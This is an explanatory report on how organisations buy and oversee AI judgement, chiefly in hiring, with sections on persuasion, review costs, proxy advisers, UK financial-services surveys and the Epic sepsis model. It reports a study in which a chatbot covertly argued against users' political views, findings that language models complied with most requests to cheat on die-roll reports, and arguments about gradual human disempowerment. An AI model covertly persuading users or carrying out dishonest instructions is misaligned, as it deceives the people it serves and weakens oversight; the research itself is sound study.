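Wording and attention influence people indirectly. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues tested a direct influence, in which an AI states its answer to a moral question. They asked 165 people in Russia to judge 18 dilemmas, such as whether to push a man into the path of a runaway railcar to save five others. One group answered alone. Another joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same scripted answers. The other two groups heard a synthetic voice, supposedly an AI. It gave one group only its answers, and gave the other a sentence or two of ethical reasoning with each answer. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what most people consider right.

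The AI that gave only answers had the least influence. On the paper's index, where a lower score means more conformity, people scored 1.56 with this AI, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.12 with the human majority. The last two scores are not reliably different, but with around 40 people in each group, the true difference between them could still be as large as the one between the two AIs.

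Participants answered aloud and then filled in a private form. In the group with human actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with 2.6% in the group with the AI that gave reasons. So people often pretended to agree with the other humans, but rarely with the AI. Venerina and colleagues suggest that the AI's reasons changed people's moral views more deeply, though they didn't check whether the change lasted. People may instead have had less reason to pretend in front of a machine.

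In interviews afterwards, people who had heard the AI's reasons described it as a guide but still considered the decisions their own. "I felt that the authorship was mine," one said. That may have been right, since a person who accepts a good argument has still made a decision. But people can have the same feeling when they don't notice the influence. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) found that people writing with AI suggestions felt in full control because they could always edit the text, even though judging the suggestions had replaced much of their own thinking about what to write. So an employer can't establish that its panel is in control by asking the members whether they feel in control.

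The moral-choice experiment also tested people one at a time, using recordings instead of a real AI. On a panel, one member might find the AI's reasons unconvincing and tell the others why.

### Covert and open persuasion

If small cues can influence people, an AI with a hidden aim might gradually persuade a group. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on individuals. In the study, 3,160 American voters used the study's own chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation, and it continued for eight weeks. Another group used a normal chatbot for the same period and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against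 their view.

The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, and the 95% confidence interval (−1.6 to 3.7) includes zero. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). This is consistent with *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), in which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found AI more persuasive in conversation than professional canvassers and champion debaters.

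The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to make its case. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users assigned to it never saw the topic. Its arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. But rarity doesn't fully explain the gap in persuasion, because users whose conversations offered more openings heard more of the arguments and were no more persuaded. Timing may also explain some of the gap, since Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

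These results make it seem less likely that an occasional biased remark from an office chatbot will change what employees think about politics. They are less reassuring about a hiring panel, where the AI can comment on the candidates at any point because the whole meeting is about them. The panel members have also asked for the AI's views, so their position is closer to that of the people in the open conversation.

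A vote can magnify the effect of persuasion on individuals. Suppose each of the five panel members decides independently and is equally likely to vote for either of two finalists. If an AI raises each member's chance of voting for the first finalist by 1 percentage point, that finalist's chance of winning rises from 50% to 51.9%. With a 21-point increase, it rises to 85%. The 1-point and 21-point shifts come from a political question, so a panel that has read the finalists' files might move much less.

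The calculation also leaves out the group's discussion. Velez and colleagues' participants each talked to the chatbot alone. On a panel, a member who has met the candidate can correct the AI in front of everyone. But a member whom the AI has persuaded can repeat its argument as her own, and the others will then hear it from a colleague they trust.

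## Why do organisations buy judgement from AI vendors?

Employers paid outsiders to judge job applicants long before they could buy AI to do it. Dell'Acqua cites an estimate that recruitment outsourcing firms handled 36% of job applications in the US in 2018. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, New York State hired one such firm to pick more than 7,000 contact tracers from about 50,000 applicants. AI vendors can sell a similar service much more cheaply. Price is a large part of their appeal, but organisations also buy because of how they divide responsibility among staff and because their competitors are buying.

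### What a vendor can offer

Economists call the choice between doing work in-house and paying a supplier a make-or-buy decision. For software, it depends heavily on volume. Suppose a screening system would cost an employer $1.5 million to build and 20 cents per application to run, while a vendor charges $1 per application. (These prices and the ones in the hiring examples below are invented.) Building saves 80 cents per application, so the employer would recover its investment only after 1,875,000 applications. At 50,000 applications a year, that would take more than 37 years. A vendor with 100 customers of that size would recover the same investment in under five months.

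Some employers couldn't build a good system at a reasonable price. Tse and Karimov, who advise companies on AI, describe in-house data scientists who invested heavily in a model that was right 60% of the time but had to reach 80% to be of much use.

A vendor's AI may also judge better than the employer's own staff. For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three real technology jobs in the US and had professional recruiters and a leading commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 interviews. A year later, the researchers checked whether the applicants had found work and how senior their jobs were. The AI's scores generally predicted this at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their opinion of an applicant's first answer carried over to the later ones. The share of women was also more than 10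 percentage points higher on the AI's shortlists. The study counted jobs with any employer, so it is only indirect evidence about who would have done best in the advertised jobs.

Many applicants dropped out when faced with the interview format that often comes with such tools, in which they record their answers alone. The reported effects imply that about 85% of applicants continued with no interview, 68% with a live online interview, and 40% with a recorded one. Many of the best-qualified applicants dropped out. An employer would not notice this loss if it checked only how well the tool ranks the people who stay.

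Organisations can buy AI to do the laborious work of gathering evidence and still leave the decision to people. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18%, and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17%. Because the last two figures are so close, the AI interviews probably led to more hires, but not to hires who stayed longer. Professional recruiters had predicted worse results.

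A make-or-buy decision depends on more than price and quality. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that using a market has its own costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing terms. The cost of checking what the supplier delivers is especially high for judgement. A buyer of steel can test a sample, but an employer usually hires a vendor to assess applicants because it can't easily tell which are best, and that also makes the vendor's assessments hard to check.

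### How the saving puts pressure on review

Suppose an employer has 50,000 applications to screen. Screening costs $6 per application if people do it ($300,000 in total) and $1 if a vendor's AI does it ($50,000), so using the AI saves $250,000. If the employer also pays people $4 per application to review the AI's results carefully, the review costs $200,000 and the saving falls to $50,000.

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study charged about $40 an hour on average, so six minutes of their time cost $4. The employer can recover most of the saving by paying for fewer minutes or having fewer applications reviewed.

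| Human review of the AI's results | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Six minutes on one application in ten | $70,000 | $230,000 |
| 90 seconds on every application | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Six minutes on every application | $250,000 | $50,000 |

Cutting the review to 90 seconds quadruples the saving, and the employer can still truthfully say that a person looks at every application. A manager who has promised the finance department a large saving will find the shorter review hard to resist.

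Whether the cut is a mistake depends on what the review achieves. Suppose the AI is wrong about 10% of applications and careful reviewers correct 40% of its errors (their *catch rate*). They correct 2,000 errors for $200,000, or $100 each. If a better AI is wrong about only 2%, the same reviewers correct 400 errors, at $500 each. (This ignores any correct results that they wrongly change.) So the case for paying reviewers weakens as the AI improves, even if they stay just as attentive.

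The $200,000 also appears in the employer's budget, while the loss of a good applicant whom the AI wrongly rejects does not. If another good applicant is available, the employer may lose almost nothing from the error, though the rejected person loses a job. An employer could therefore reduce the review without misjudging its own interests.

### Who should have the last word?

Buying AI can lead people to cut review. They may also make less effort once an AI shares the work. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model of authority to ask when an employer should let the AI decide rather than a person.

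In the hiring case, the AI identifies the candidate who is best for the employer, worth *B*, with probability *E*. A manager identifies his own favourite with probability *e*, and a higher *e* costs him more effort. His favourite is worth *αB* to the employer. If the AI has the final say, its choice goes through whenever it has one, and the manager's goes through otherwise. The employer's expected payoff is

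AI decides: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

If the manager has the final say, he picks his favourite when he has one and otherwise accepts the AI's choice:

manager decides: *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*.

How hard the manager works depends on who decides. If the AI decides, his effort matters only when the AI finds nobody. If he decides, his effort always matters, but he gains less from it the more he likes the AI's choice. Suppose his own favourite is worth 1 to him, the AI's choice is worth a share *β* of that, and the cost of effort is *e*²/2. He then chooses *e* = 1 − *E* if the AI decides and *e* = 1 − *βE* if he does.

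The next table uses these formulas with *α* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.5. With these values, the manager's favourite is nearly as good for the employer as the best candidate, but the manager likes the AI's choice only half as much as his own.

| *E*: how often the AI finds the best candidate | Manager's *e* if the AI decides | Employer's payoff | Manager's *e* if he decides | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
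| 0% (no AI) | 100% | 0.90*B* | 100% | 0.90*B* |
| 25% | 75% | 0.76*B* | 88% | 0.82*B* |
| 50% | 50% | 0.73*B* | 75% | 0.80*B* |
| 75% | 25% | 0.81*B* | 63% | 0.84*B* |
| 95% | 5% | 0.95*B* | 53% | 0.92*B* |

An employer is worse off with an AI that finds the best candidate half the time than with no AI, because the manager makes less effort and the AI's help doesn't make up for it. The employer would even do better with an AI that succeeds only a quarter of the time, and so might prefer a less reliable AI. With a weak or middling AI, the employer does better to leave the decision to the manager, because that keeps him working. Once the AI succeeds more than 87.5% of the time, the employer should let it decide.

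Athey and colleagues name four kinds of AI that an employer might want. *Replacement AI* is good enough to decide without people. *Augmentation AI* advises people who decide, and improving it helps. *Unreliable AI* decides, but the employer keeps it weaker than it could be so that people continue to work. *Antagonistic AI* advises people while favouring options they dislike, which gives them a reason to investigate for themselves. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, gives an example in which managers prefer to hire people who resemble them. An unbiased AI might provoke such managers into reading every application to argue for the candidates they like, so they would work harder, but partly to defeat the AI's purpose.

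These results depend on the manager's effort responding strongly to the AI. In the table, he always finds a candidate when he has no AI, which is a generous assumption. His aims also have to be close to the employer's. If *α* were 0.5, every improvement in an AI with the final say would leave the employer better off. Employers can also keep people working without making the software worse.

The basic model also assumes that the AI's objectives match the employer's exactly, which is doubtful for vendor AI. Athey and colleagues allow for this in an extension where the AI sometimes recommends a worse option. If the AI always has a candidate, but one candidate in five is worth only half of *B*, the employer gets 0.8*B* + 0.1*B* = 0.9*B* on average, no more than the manager would have achieved alone.

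The experimental support is weak, because Dell'Acqua's recruiters did not clearly make worse decisions with a better AI. He reports that the difference he did find came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, which would be a concern for employers that rely on senior staff to catch errors. Collins doubts that the accuracy difference would appear if the experiment were repeated, and concludes that employers should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks.

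### Why better AI makes attention more expensive

Later models lead to similar conclusions in different ways. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, who found that, under certain pay schemes, the cost of keeping people attentive can grow rapidly as AI becomes more accurate.

Suppose an employer can't see how hard a reviewer works, so it pays her a bonus whenever the final decision is right. A careful review takes effort she values at $4 and catches every error. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she would earn the bonus that often without checking anything, so her effort raises her chance of earning it by only 10 percentage points. The bonus has to be at least $4 ÷ 0.10 = $40 to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the bonus has to be at least $400. For 50,000 applications, even the $40 bonus would cost $2 million,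 far more than the AI saves. The employer could recover the money by fining reviewers for errors, but few people would accept such a job.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, says firms may respond by delaying the adoption of advanced AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The summary also suggests a more attractive option, an AI that is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others. If nearly all the AI's errors on the 50,000 applications concerned 5,000 people who were changing careers, the employer could have people review just those applications for $20,000 and keep $230,000 of its saving.

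An employer may also want its staff to stay good enough to take over if the AI fails. In *The Institutional Window* (2026), people's skill grows when they work on cases where the AI fails, and fades when they leave cases to the AI. If *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* the speed of learning and *γ* the speed of forgetting, the share of cases that people must work on to keep their skill constant is

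*h* = *γ* ÷ (*φπ* + *γ*).

Suppose learning is ten times as fast as forgetting. People must then work on half of all cases if the AI fails in 10% of them, and on 91% if it fails in 1%. If the employer paid full price for that 91%, its saving would fall from $250,000 to about $23,000.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. *The Institutional Window* also considers people who learn from checking correct answers, and finds that better AI still raises the share of cases people must work on, unless they learn equally from both kinds of case. But if they learn half as much from a correct case as from a failure, that share is about 15% with the weaker AI and 17% with the stronger one, which many employers could afford.

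*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) likewise finds that more AI assistance can lower productivity if people's skills depend on how they work or if the AI's reliability varies. All of these results come from mathematical models, so they show how buying better AI could backfire but not how often it does.

### Imitation, separate budgets and defaults

Not every purchase follows a calculation like the ones above. The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell argued in 1983 that organisations facing uncertainty tend to copy others that seem successful. Their argument fits AI well, because buyers find AI hard to judge and can easily see what their peers use. Avery and colleagues cite estimates that more than half of US firms, and between 94% and 98% of the 500 largest, use AI in recruitment.

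Such figures can't show whether firms are copying each other, since firms would also buy the same tool if it worked well for all of them. Copying can also be sensible if the first buyers tested the product. But if ten firms use a tool and nine of them bought it because the first one did, an eleventh firm that is reassured by the number of customers is relying on one firm's judgement.

The people who buy a system often don't make decisions with it. Tse and Karimov write that business leaders who choose AI often depend entirely on their data scientists to assess it, and that some will buy only if two or more departments commit to using it. In the hiring case, the human resources department might buy the screening tool and get the $200,000 saving from a 90-second review. If the tool picks badly, the department that needed the new employee suffers the consequences. The panel may have had no say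 in whether to use AI or which system to use.

Organisations sometimes get AI judgement without deciding to buy it. An employer may already use software to store job applications, and an update may add a score beside each name. The employer then never compares costs or asks who should review the results. Recruiters have to ignore the scores deliberately, and if the list is sorted by score, even those who distrust the scores will read the top names first.

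### Does buying AI let people avoid blame?

Delegating a decision can also make people feel less responsible for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* by giving people a chance to cheat. Participants privately saw ten die rolls and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. In the first study, 597 people either reported the numbers themselves or had a machine do it, and the way they instructed the machine varied.

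| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated more when they could do so without saying it explicitly. In a second study of 801 people, delegating was optional, and those who delegated behaved similarly.

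How vague the instructions are seems to matter more than whether a machine or a person receives them. In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and they were not reliably more likely to ask machines to cheat than to ask other people. However, four language models complied with 79% to 98% of the requests for full cheating, while human agents often refused, even though refusing cost them money. Explicitly forbidding false reports reduced the models' compliance. These models are old, and current ones might refuse more often.

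An employer might never tell a recruiter to avoid applicants likely to take parental leave, but it could ask a vendor for candidates who will be "available and committed". The vendor's system might then learn from past data to avoid the same applicants. Nobody would have requested discrimination, and no recruiter would have had the chance to object. The die-roll experiments make this seem plausible, but their participants cheated for a few cents and harmed no other participant. They also had no boss or customer to answer to, so the experiments are better evidence of how people protect their self-image than of how they escape blame from others.

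Fear of blame can also stop organisations from buying. Tse and Karimov have often seen assessment teams agree that a product is good while few members are willing to vouch for it, because if it failed, everyone would blame the person who bought it. This observation comes from consulting work, not a survey, but it is consistent with the appeal of blame-shifting, because a purchase has one identifiable sponsor, while the thousands of decisions that follow have many participants who can each blame the system. The sponsor's risk shrinks once most competitors have bought the same product, so fear of blame may slow the first purchases and speed up later ones.

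### The precedent of proxy advisers

Investors have bought judgement in this way for decades. Shareholders vote on directors, mergers and other matters at company meetings, and firms that manage other people's money often vote on their clients' behalf. Reading a proposal takes as long for an investor with $10,000 in a company as for one with $10 billion. Proxy advisers, of which ISS and Glass Lewis are the best known, study each proposal once and sell their recommendations to many investors.

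Regulation added to the demand. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, traces the practice to a 1988 letter from the US Department of Labor, which treated voting as part of a pension manager's duty to clients. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose investment management division Daly directs, adopted its own voting rule in 2003. Investment firms gradually came to believe they should vote on everything, and proxy advisers expanded from research into handling the whole process. Daly concedes that the SEC's actions may have made firms see the advisers as "a de facto regulatory safe harbor", as well as the cheapest way to vote. SEC letters, since withdrawn, had indicated that firms with a conflict of interest could avoid it by outsourcing their votes, and many firms then outsourced ordinary votes too.

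Daly accuses the advisers of imposing social and political views on companies, and ISS and Glass Lewis have repeatedly denied wrongdoing. His explanation of the demand is convincing either way. The firms that bought the advice had thousands of decisions to make and little to gain from each one, and following a recognised expert gave them a defence.

Saini (2026), in *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US*, reported in January on an internal memo in which the bank said it no longer needed outside voting recommendations in the US. It planned to rely on its own AI tool, Proxy IQ, which analyses data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings. Romanek, in *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the tool would also give recommendations to the portfolio managers who run the funds. The bank had earlier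 said it would replace the advisers' recommendations with the work of its in-house stewardship team.

This brought judgement back in-house only partly. The bank can now choose the criteria behind the recommendations and change them when it disagrees. But if portfolio managers approve Proxy IQ's recommendations without studying the proposals, they have only replaced one adviser with another. And if the tool runs on an outside company's language model, the bank still depends on a supplier for some of the judgement.

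The move could at least add an independent opinion to a concentrated market. According to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*, the US Justice Department has raised "significant competition concerns" about the concentration of proxy advisers' power. But much of that independence would disappear if other investors built their own tools on the same one or two AI models.

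Instead of making or buying a judgement, an organisation can sometimes leave the decision alone. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, from December 2026, confirms that investment firms and their clients can agree not to vote. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026), firms can also copy the overall result of other shareholders' votes or let the investors in a fund vote for themselves. Widespread abstention would do modest harm, since the SEC cites an estimate that about 3% of company meetings would have too few votes to be valid if index funds stayed away. An employer can't refuse to choose among its applicants, but it could reduce the number of judgements it needs, for example by closing a vacancy after the first 100 applications.

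### Does competition push people out of decisions?

A firm may prefer to keep people in its decisions but be unable to afford it. Suppose two recruitment agencies each spend $1 on AI and $4 on human review to screen an application, and charge clients $6, for a profit of $1. One drops the human review and charges $4. It makes $3 per application and takes clients from the other, which drops its own review in response. They undercut each other until both charge $2 and make the same $1 profit as before, but without anyone reading the applications.

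Speed can have the same effect as price. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* describes a Confluent survey of UK business leaders in which 92% said senior decisions had become faster over the past three years, and 59% said colleagues' use of AI had raised expectations of fast or instant decisions. Confluent sells technology that feeds data to AI systems, so it has an interest in such findings. The survey also records only what leaders believe about the pressure on them, and doesn't show whether that pressure has removed anyone from a decision.

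Applicants are competing too. Dell'Acqua mentions websites where they can run a CV through software like the employer's and adjust it before applying. He sees this as a reason to keep a person involved, since a person might notice when a well-adjusted CV comes from an unqualified applicant. But it could also lead employers to buy stronger filters, and applicants to buy stronger tools to get past them.

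*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this reasoning to whole societies. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, so both have had to take account of what people want. As AI replaces human work and thought, that dependence weakens. Each replacement can be sensible for whoever makes it, and an organisation that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. The effects can reinforce one another, because economic power influences culture and politics, which influence the economy. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system ever seizes power.

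Competition rewards quality as well as low cost, so the most profitable arrangement sometimes includes people. If clients could see that unreviewed shortlists were worse by more than $4 per application, the agency that kept its reviewers would keep its customers. The recruitment firm that Jabarian and Henkel studied got better results from AI while its recruiters made all the decisions. But competition rewards quality less reliably in cases like hiring, where clients never learn about the good applicants they missed.

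Governments could also change the incentives by requiring both agencies to carry out the review, so that neither would lose clients by doing it. Such a law works best within one market. An agency abroad might escape it, and a government that worries about falling behind other countries may not want to impose it.

Owning shares and voting give people formal authority, but they can keep that authority and still let others work out how to use it. Investors who outsourced their votes did this while keeping every legal right they had. People could therefore lose influence even while they own the companies and elect the governments. AI systems could warn them when this is happening, which would help a great deal if the systems served them faithfully.

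The argument that human reviewers improve quality will probably also weaken as AI improves. Once the AI judges applicants better than the reviewers do, the reviewers may make the shortlist worse as well as more expensive. People might still want a human to have some influence over who gets a job. But if the clients who pay for screening don't value that influence, an agency that provides it will have to bear the cost itself.

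## How much of a vendor's AI can the buyer see, test and change?

An employer that builds its own screening software can inspect it, experiment on it and rewrite it. An employer that buys access to a vendor's AI usually sees only the applications it sends, the scores it gets back and whatever documents the vendor supplies. The buyer can still have a lot of control if it can check the scores against its own evidence and act on what it finds. But checking takes money and skill, and the vendor can change the AI afterwards.

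### What financial firms know about the AI they buy

UK regulators have asked financial firms about this in some detail. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents its fourth AI survey with the FCA. According to DIGIT, 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) gives the main figures on vendors. A *high-materiality system* is one that a firm rates among the most consequential it uses.

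| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third parties' share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third parties' share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality systems as a share of all AI systems | 16% | 7% |

These figures imply that in 2024 firms rated about 17% of the systems they bought and 16% of those they built as high-materiality. In 2026 they gave that rating to about 10% of the systems they bought and 5% of those they built. Both shares fell because firms added many minor systems, but a bought system is now nearly twice as likely as an in-house one to be rated high-materiality.

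Firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. When the regulators asked how they understood their high-materiality systems, 77% cited deep knowledge of those they had built, compared with 24% for those they had bought. For bought systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. Vendor assurance can include honest and careful test results, but they come from the company selling the product, and a contract may compensate the buyer for a failure without helping the buyer notice it.

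Firms that build their own systems may not fully understand them either. A Bank of England witness told a UK parliamentary committee that only 34% of managers felt they fully understood the complexities of the models their firms were using.

Banks have long used model risk management, in which they list their models, have someone independent test each one, and limit what it may do. The most common difficulty in the 2026 survey, named by 54% of respondents, was applying this practice to vendors' models. Earlier that year, MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reported a similar finding from the FCA's work with about 140 firms, which struggled to judge whether suppliers' use of AI fitted the firms' own limits on risk.

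Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% use AI agents for decision support, 46% let agents act within predefined rules, and 22% let them act with human approval for certain actions. Only 2% have agents with broad autonomy. A firm can appear in several of these groups. No more than 9% expect to use agents within a year for sensitive steps such as making payments or approving outcomes for customers.

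Firms seem better at setting rules for AI than at monitoring it afterwards. DIGIT reports that 94% have firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half monitor their systems on an ongoing basis, and about half review them periodically. A check before launch can't reveal a fault that appears later, when the applicants, the market or the model changes.

### How far the survey can be trusted

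The regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part, and caution against comparing them directly with earlier years. The 2024 survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, so some of the apparent change may come from differences in which firms answered.

The percentages are also shares of systems, not of firms. Ten firms account for 43% of the systems in the survey, and almost half of the respondents reported ten systems or fewer. If those ten firms bought 30% of their systems and the rest bought 46% of theirs (invented figures), the total would still be 39%, which would describe neither group well.

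The firms described themselves as having "deep knowledge", and nobody tested that claim. Other industries probably know less about their vendors' AI than banks do, because banks have specialist teams that test models and regulators who ask about them. An employer with a small human resources department and a screening tool has neither.

A week before the survey appeared, the regulator, the FCA, published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). A law firm's summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists three areas: the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep working when something fails. The FCA warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O’Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026). Here the word means depending on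 a supplier, which can be dangerous even if all the AI's recommendations are right.

LawFuel's summary advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complains that the FCA's findings reveal little about what the regulator expects. This lack of clarity matters more if the FCA takes enforcement action, as lawyers predict in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, which mentions failings at more than 200 companies.

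### Testing a model from the outside

A buyer doesn't need to see inside a model to find out how well it works. Suppose that the vendor tells the hiring panel's employer that its AI agrees with expert recruiters 90% of the time. The employer takes 400 old applications that its most careful recruiters have judged, removes their verdicts, and sends the applications to the AI. The AI agrees with the recruiters on 340, or 85%. The margin of error for a test of this size is about 3.5 percentage points, so the vendor's figure is probably too high for this employer's applicants. A test with 50 applications would have a margin of about 10 points and couldn't settle the matter. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the other hiring examples below.)

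A fault that affects few people can also go unnoticed in an average. If 2% of applicants are changing careers, the 400 applications will include only about eight from career changers, and the AI could reject far too many of them without much effect on the total. To find the fault, the employer would have to collect perhaps 100 such applications and test them separately, which it would think to do only if it already suspected the problem.

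Agreement with recruiters is also an imperfect standard. Avery and colleagues found that a commercial AI predicted applicants' later careers better than professional recruiters did, so the recruiters will be wrong in some disagreements. Job performance would be a better standard, but the employer observes it only for the people it hired.

Generative AI is harder to test because it can produce different text each time, and its summaries can mislead without containing a false statement. DIGIT reports that generative AI makes up 56% of the systems in the 2026 survey.

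### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals usually learn what happened to their patients, so a vendor's claims are easier to check there. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model, although Epic had published little about how well it worked.

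Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). In 63% of comparisons between a patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gave the higher score to the patient who developed it. Epic's documents gave figures between 76% and 83%, and guessing would achieve 50%.

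The practical results were worse than that figure may suggest. At the alert level the hospital used, the model would have flagged 6,971 of the stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays that did. It caught only 183 cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, which are the cases where an alert is most useful.

Epic objected that the researchers had not first adjusted the model to their hospital, as customers were supposed to. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) also found some evidence that the model could help. In their randomised trial of about 600 emergency patients, those whose alerts went to doctors and pharmacists received antibiotics roughly 40 minutes sooner. A weak model can improve care if somebody acts promptly on its correct alerts. Even so, a hospital that relied on Epic's accuracy figures would have expected far fewer missed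 cases and false alarms.

In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company changed the definition of when sepsis begins, made the model depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

Later research helps to explain how a model can look much better than it is. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) again studied the original model at Michigan. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when scores from the whole hospital stay were counted. The figure fell to 62% when only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted, and to 53% when only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, were counted. The model was apparently picking up signs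 that doctors already suspected sepsis, and it gave them little new information.

A hiring tool could mislead its buyer in the same way. If the AI scores candidates after reading the interviewers' notes, it may match the panel's decisions closely because it has learned to recognise the panel's enthusiasm. The employer should therefore test the AI with only the information it will have when people need its advice.

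### When the vendor changes the model

Test results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. If the employer takes six weeks to complete a test and the vendor updates the model every month, the employer will never have results for the version it is using.

Only 48 firms answered the UK survey's question about vendor updates, and about a quarter of them reported updates that take effect automatically. Even if those 48 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 15% to 39%. The survey shows that updates bypass the buyer's review at some regulated firms, but it is weak evidence of how common this is.

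An update that improves a model overall can still make it worse at a particular task. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version was less likely to work through the steps when asked to. The cheaper GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. These models are long obsolete, but the results show why a buyer can't assume that a newer version will be at least as good at the buyer's own task.

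The employer can check updates with little work by reusing its 400 test applications. Suppose 12 decisions change when it sends them twice to the same version, because the AI's answers vary a little by chance, and 32 change after an update. Recruiters can read those 32 files in an afternoon and see whether the new decisions are better. If 15 of the 32 are rejections of career changers, the employer has found a problem it would have missed if it had seen only a small change in overall accuracy.

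To do this, the employer has to know that an update has happened, and it may not. The screening vendor may rent a language model from another company, which can change or withdraw it. The vendor could then honestly tell the employer that its product hasn't changed, even though the scores are drifting.

Delaying updates is risky too, because they often fix security flaws and known errors. A hospital that had kept the original sepsis model to avoid disruption would have missed Epic's improvements. A sensible compromise is to install urgent security fixes immediately and test any change that could alter the AI's judgements before it affects real applicants.

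### Losing the means to leave

A buyer that dislikes an update can threaten to leave, but the threat tends to become less believable over time. Suppose the employer had ten experienced screeners when it bought the AI, and each year a fifth of those remaining leave and are not replaced. About five are left after three years, and about three after five years. The screeners who leave could also have judged the 400 test applications, so as they go, the employer loses its ability both to check the AI and to do without it.

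Changing to another vendor has its own price. The employer has to test the new system, connect it to its other software, retrain staff and perhaps run both systems for a while. Economists call these switching costs. If the employer will screen *N* applications over the period it is planning for, pays its present vendor *p* for each, and could pay an equally good rival *q*, then leaving is worthwhile only if

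*N*(*p* − *q*) > *S*,

where *S* is the cost of switching. Suppose *S* is $60,000, the employer plans three years ahead and screens 50,000 applications a year, and the rival charges $1. The present vendor can then charge up to $1.40 before the employer gains by leaving.

The vendor can use the same freedom to let quality decline. If each wrong judgement costs the employer $20, an extra 2 percentage points of errors costs it 40 cents per application. So even an employer that notices the decline, and knows of a better product at the same price, may be right to stay with the vendor.

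An exit plan reduces this problem only if it works, and the surest way to find out is to try it. The employer could export its records and check that a rival vendor's system can read them, or have people screen one month's applications without the AI. At nine minutes each, about 4,200 applications would take 625 hours, or a month of full-time work for roughly four people. If the employer no longer has four people who can do this, it can't rely on a plan to return to manual screening.

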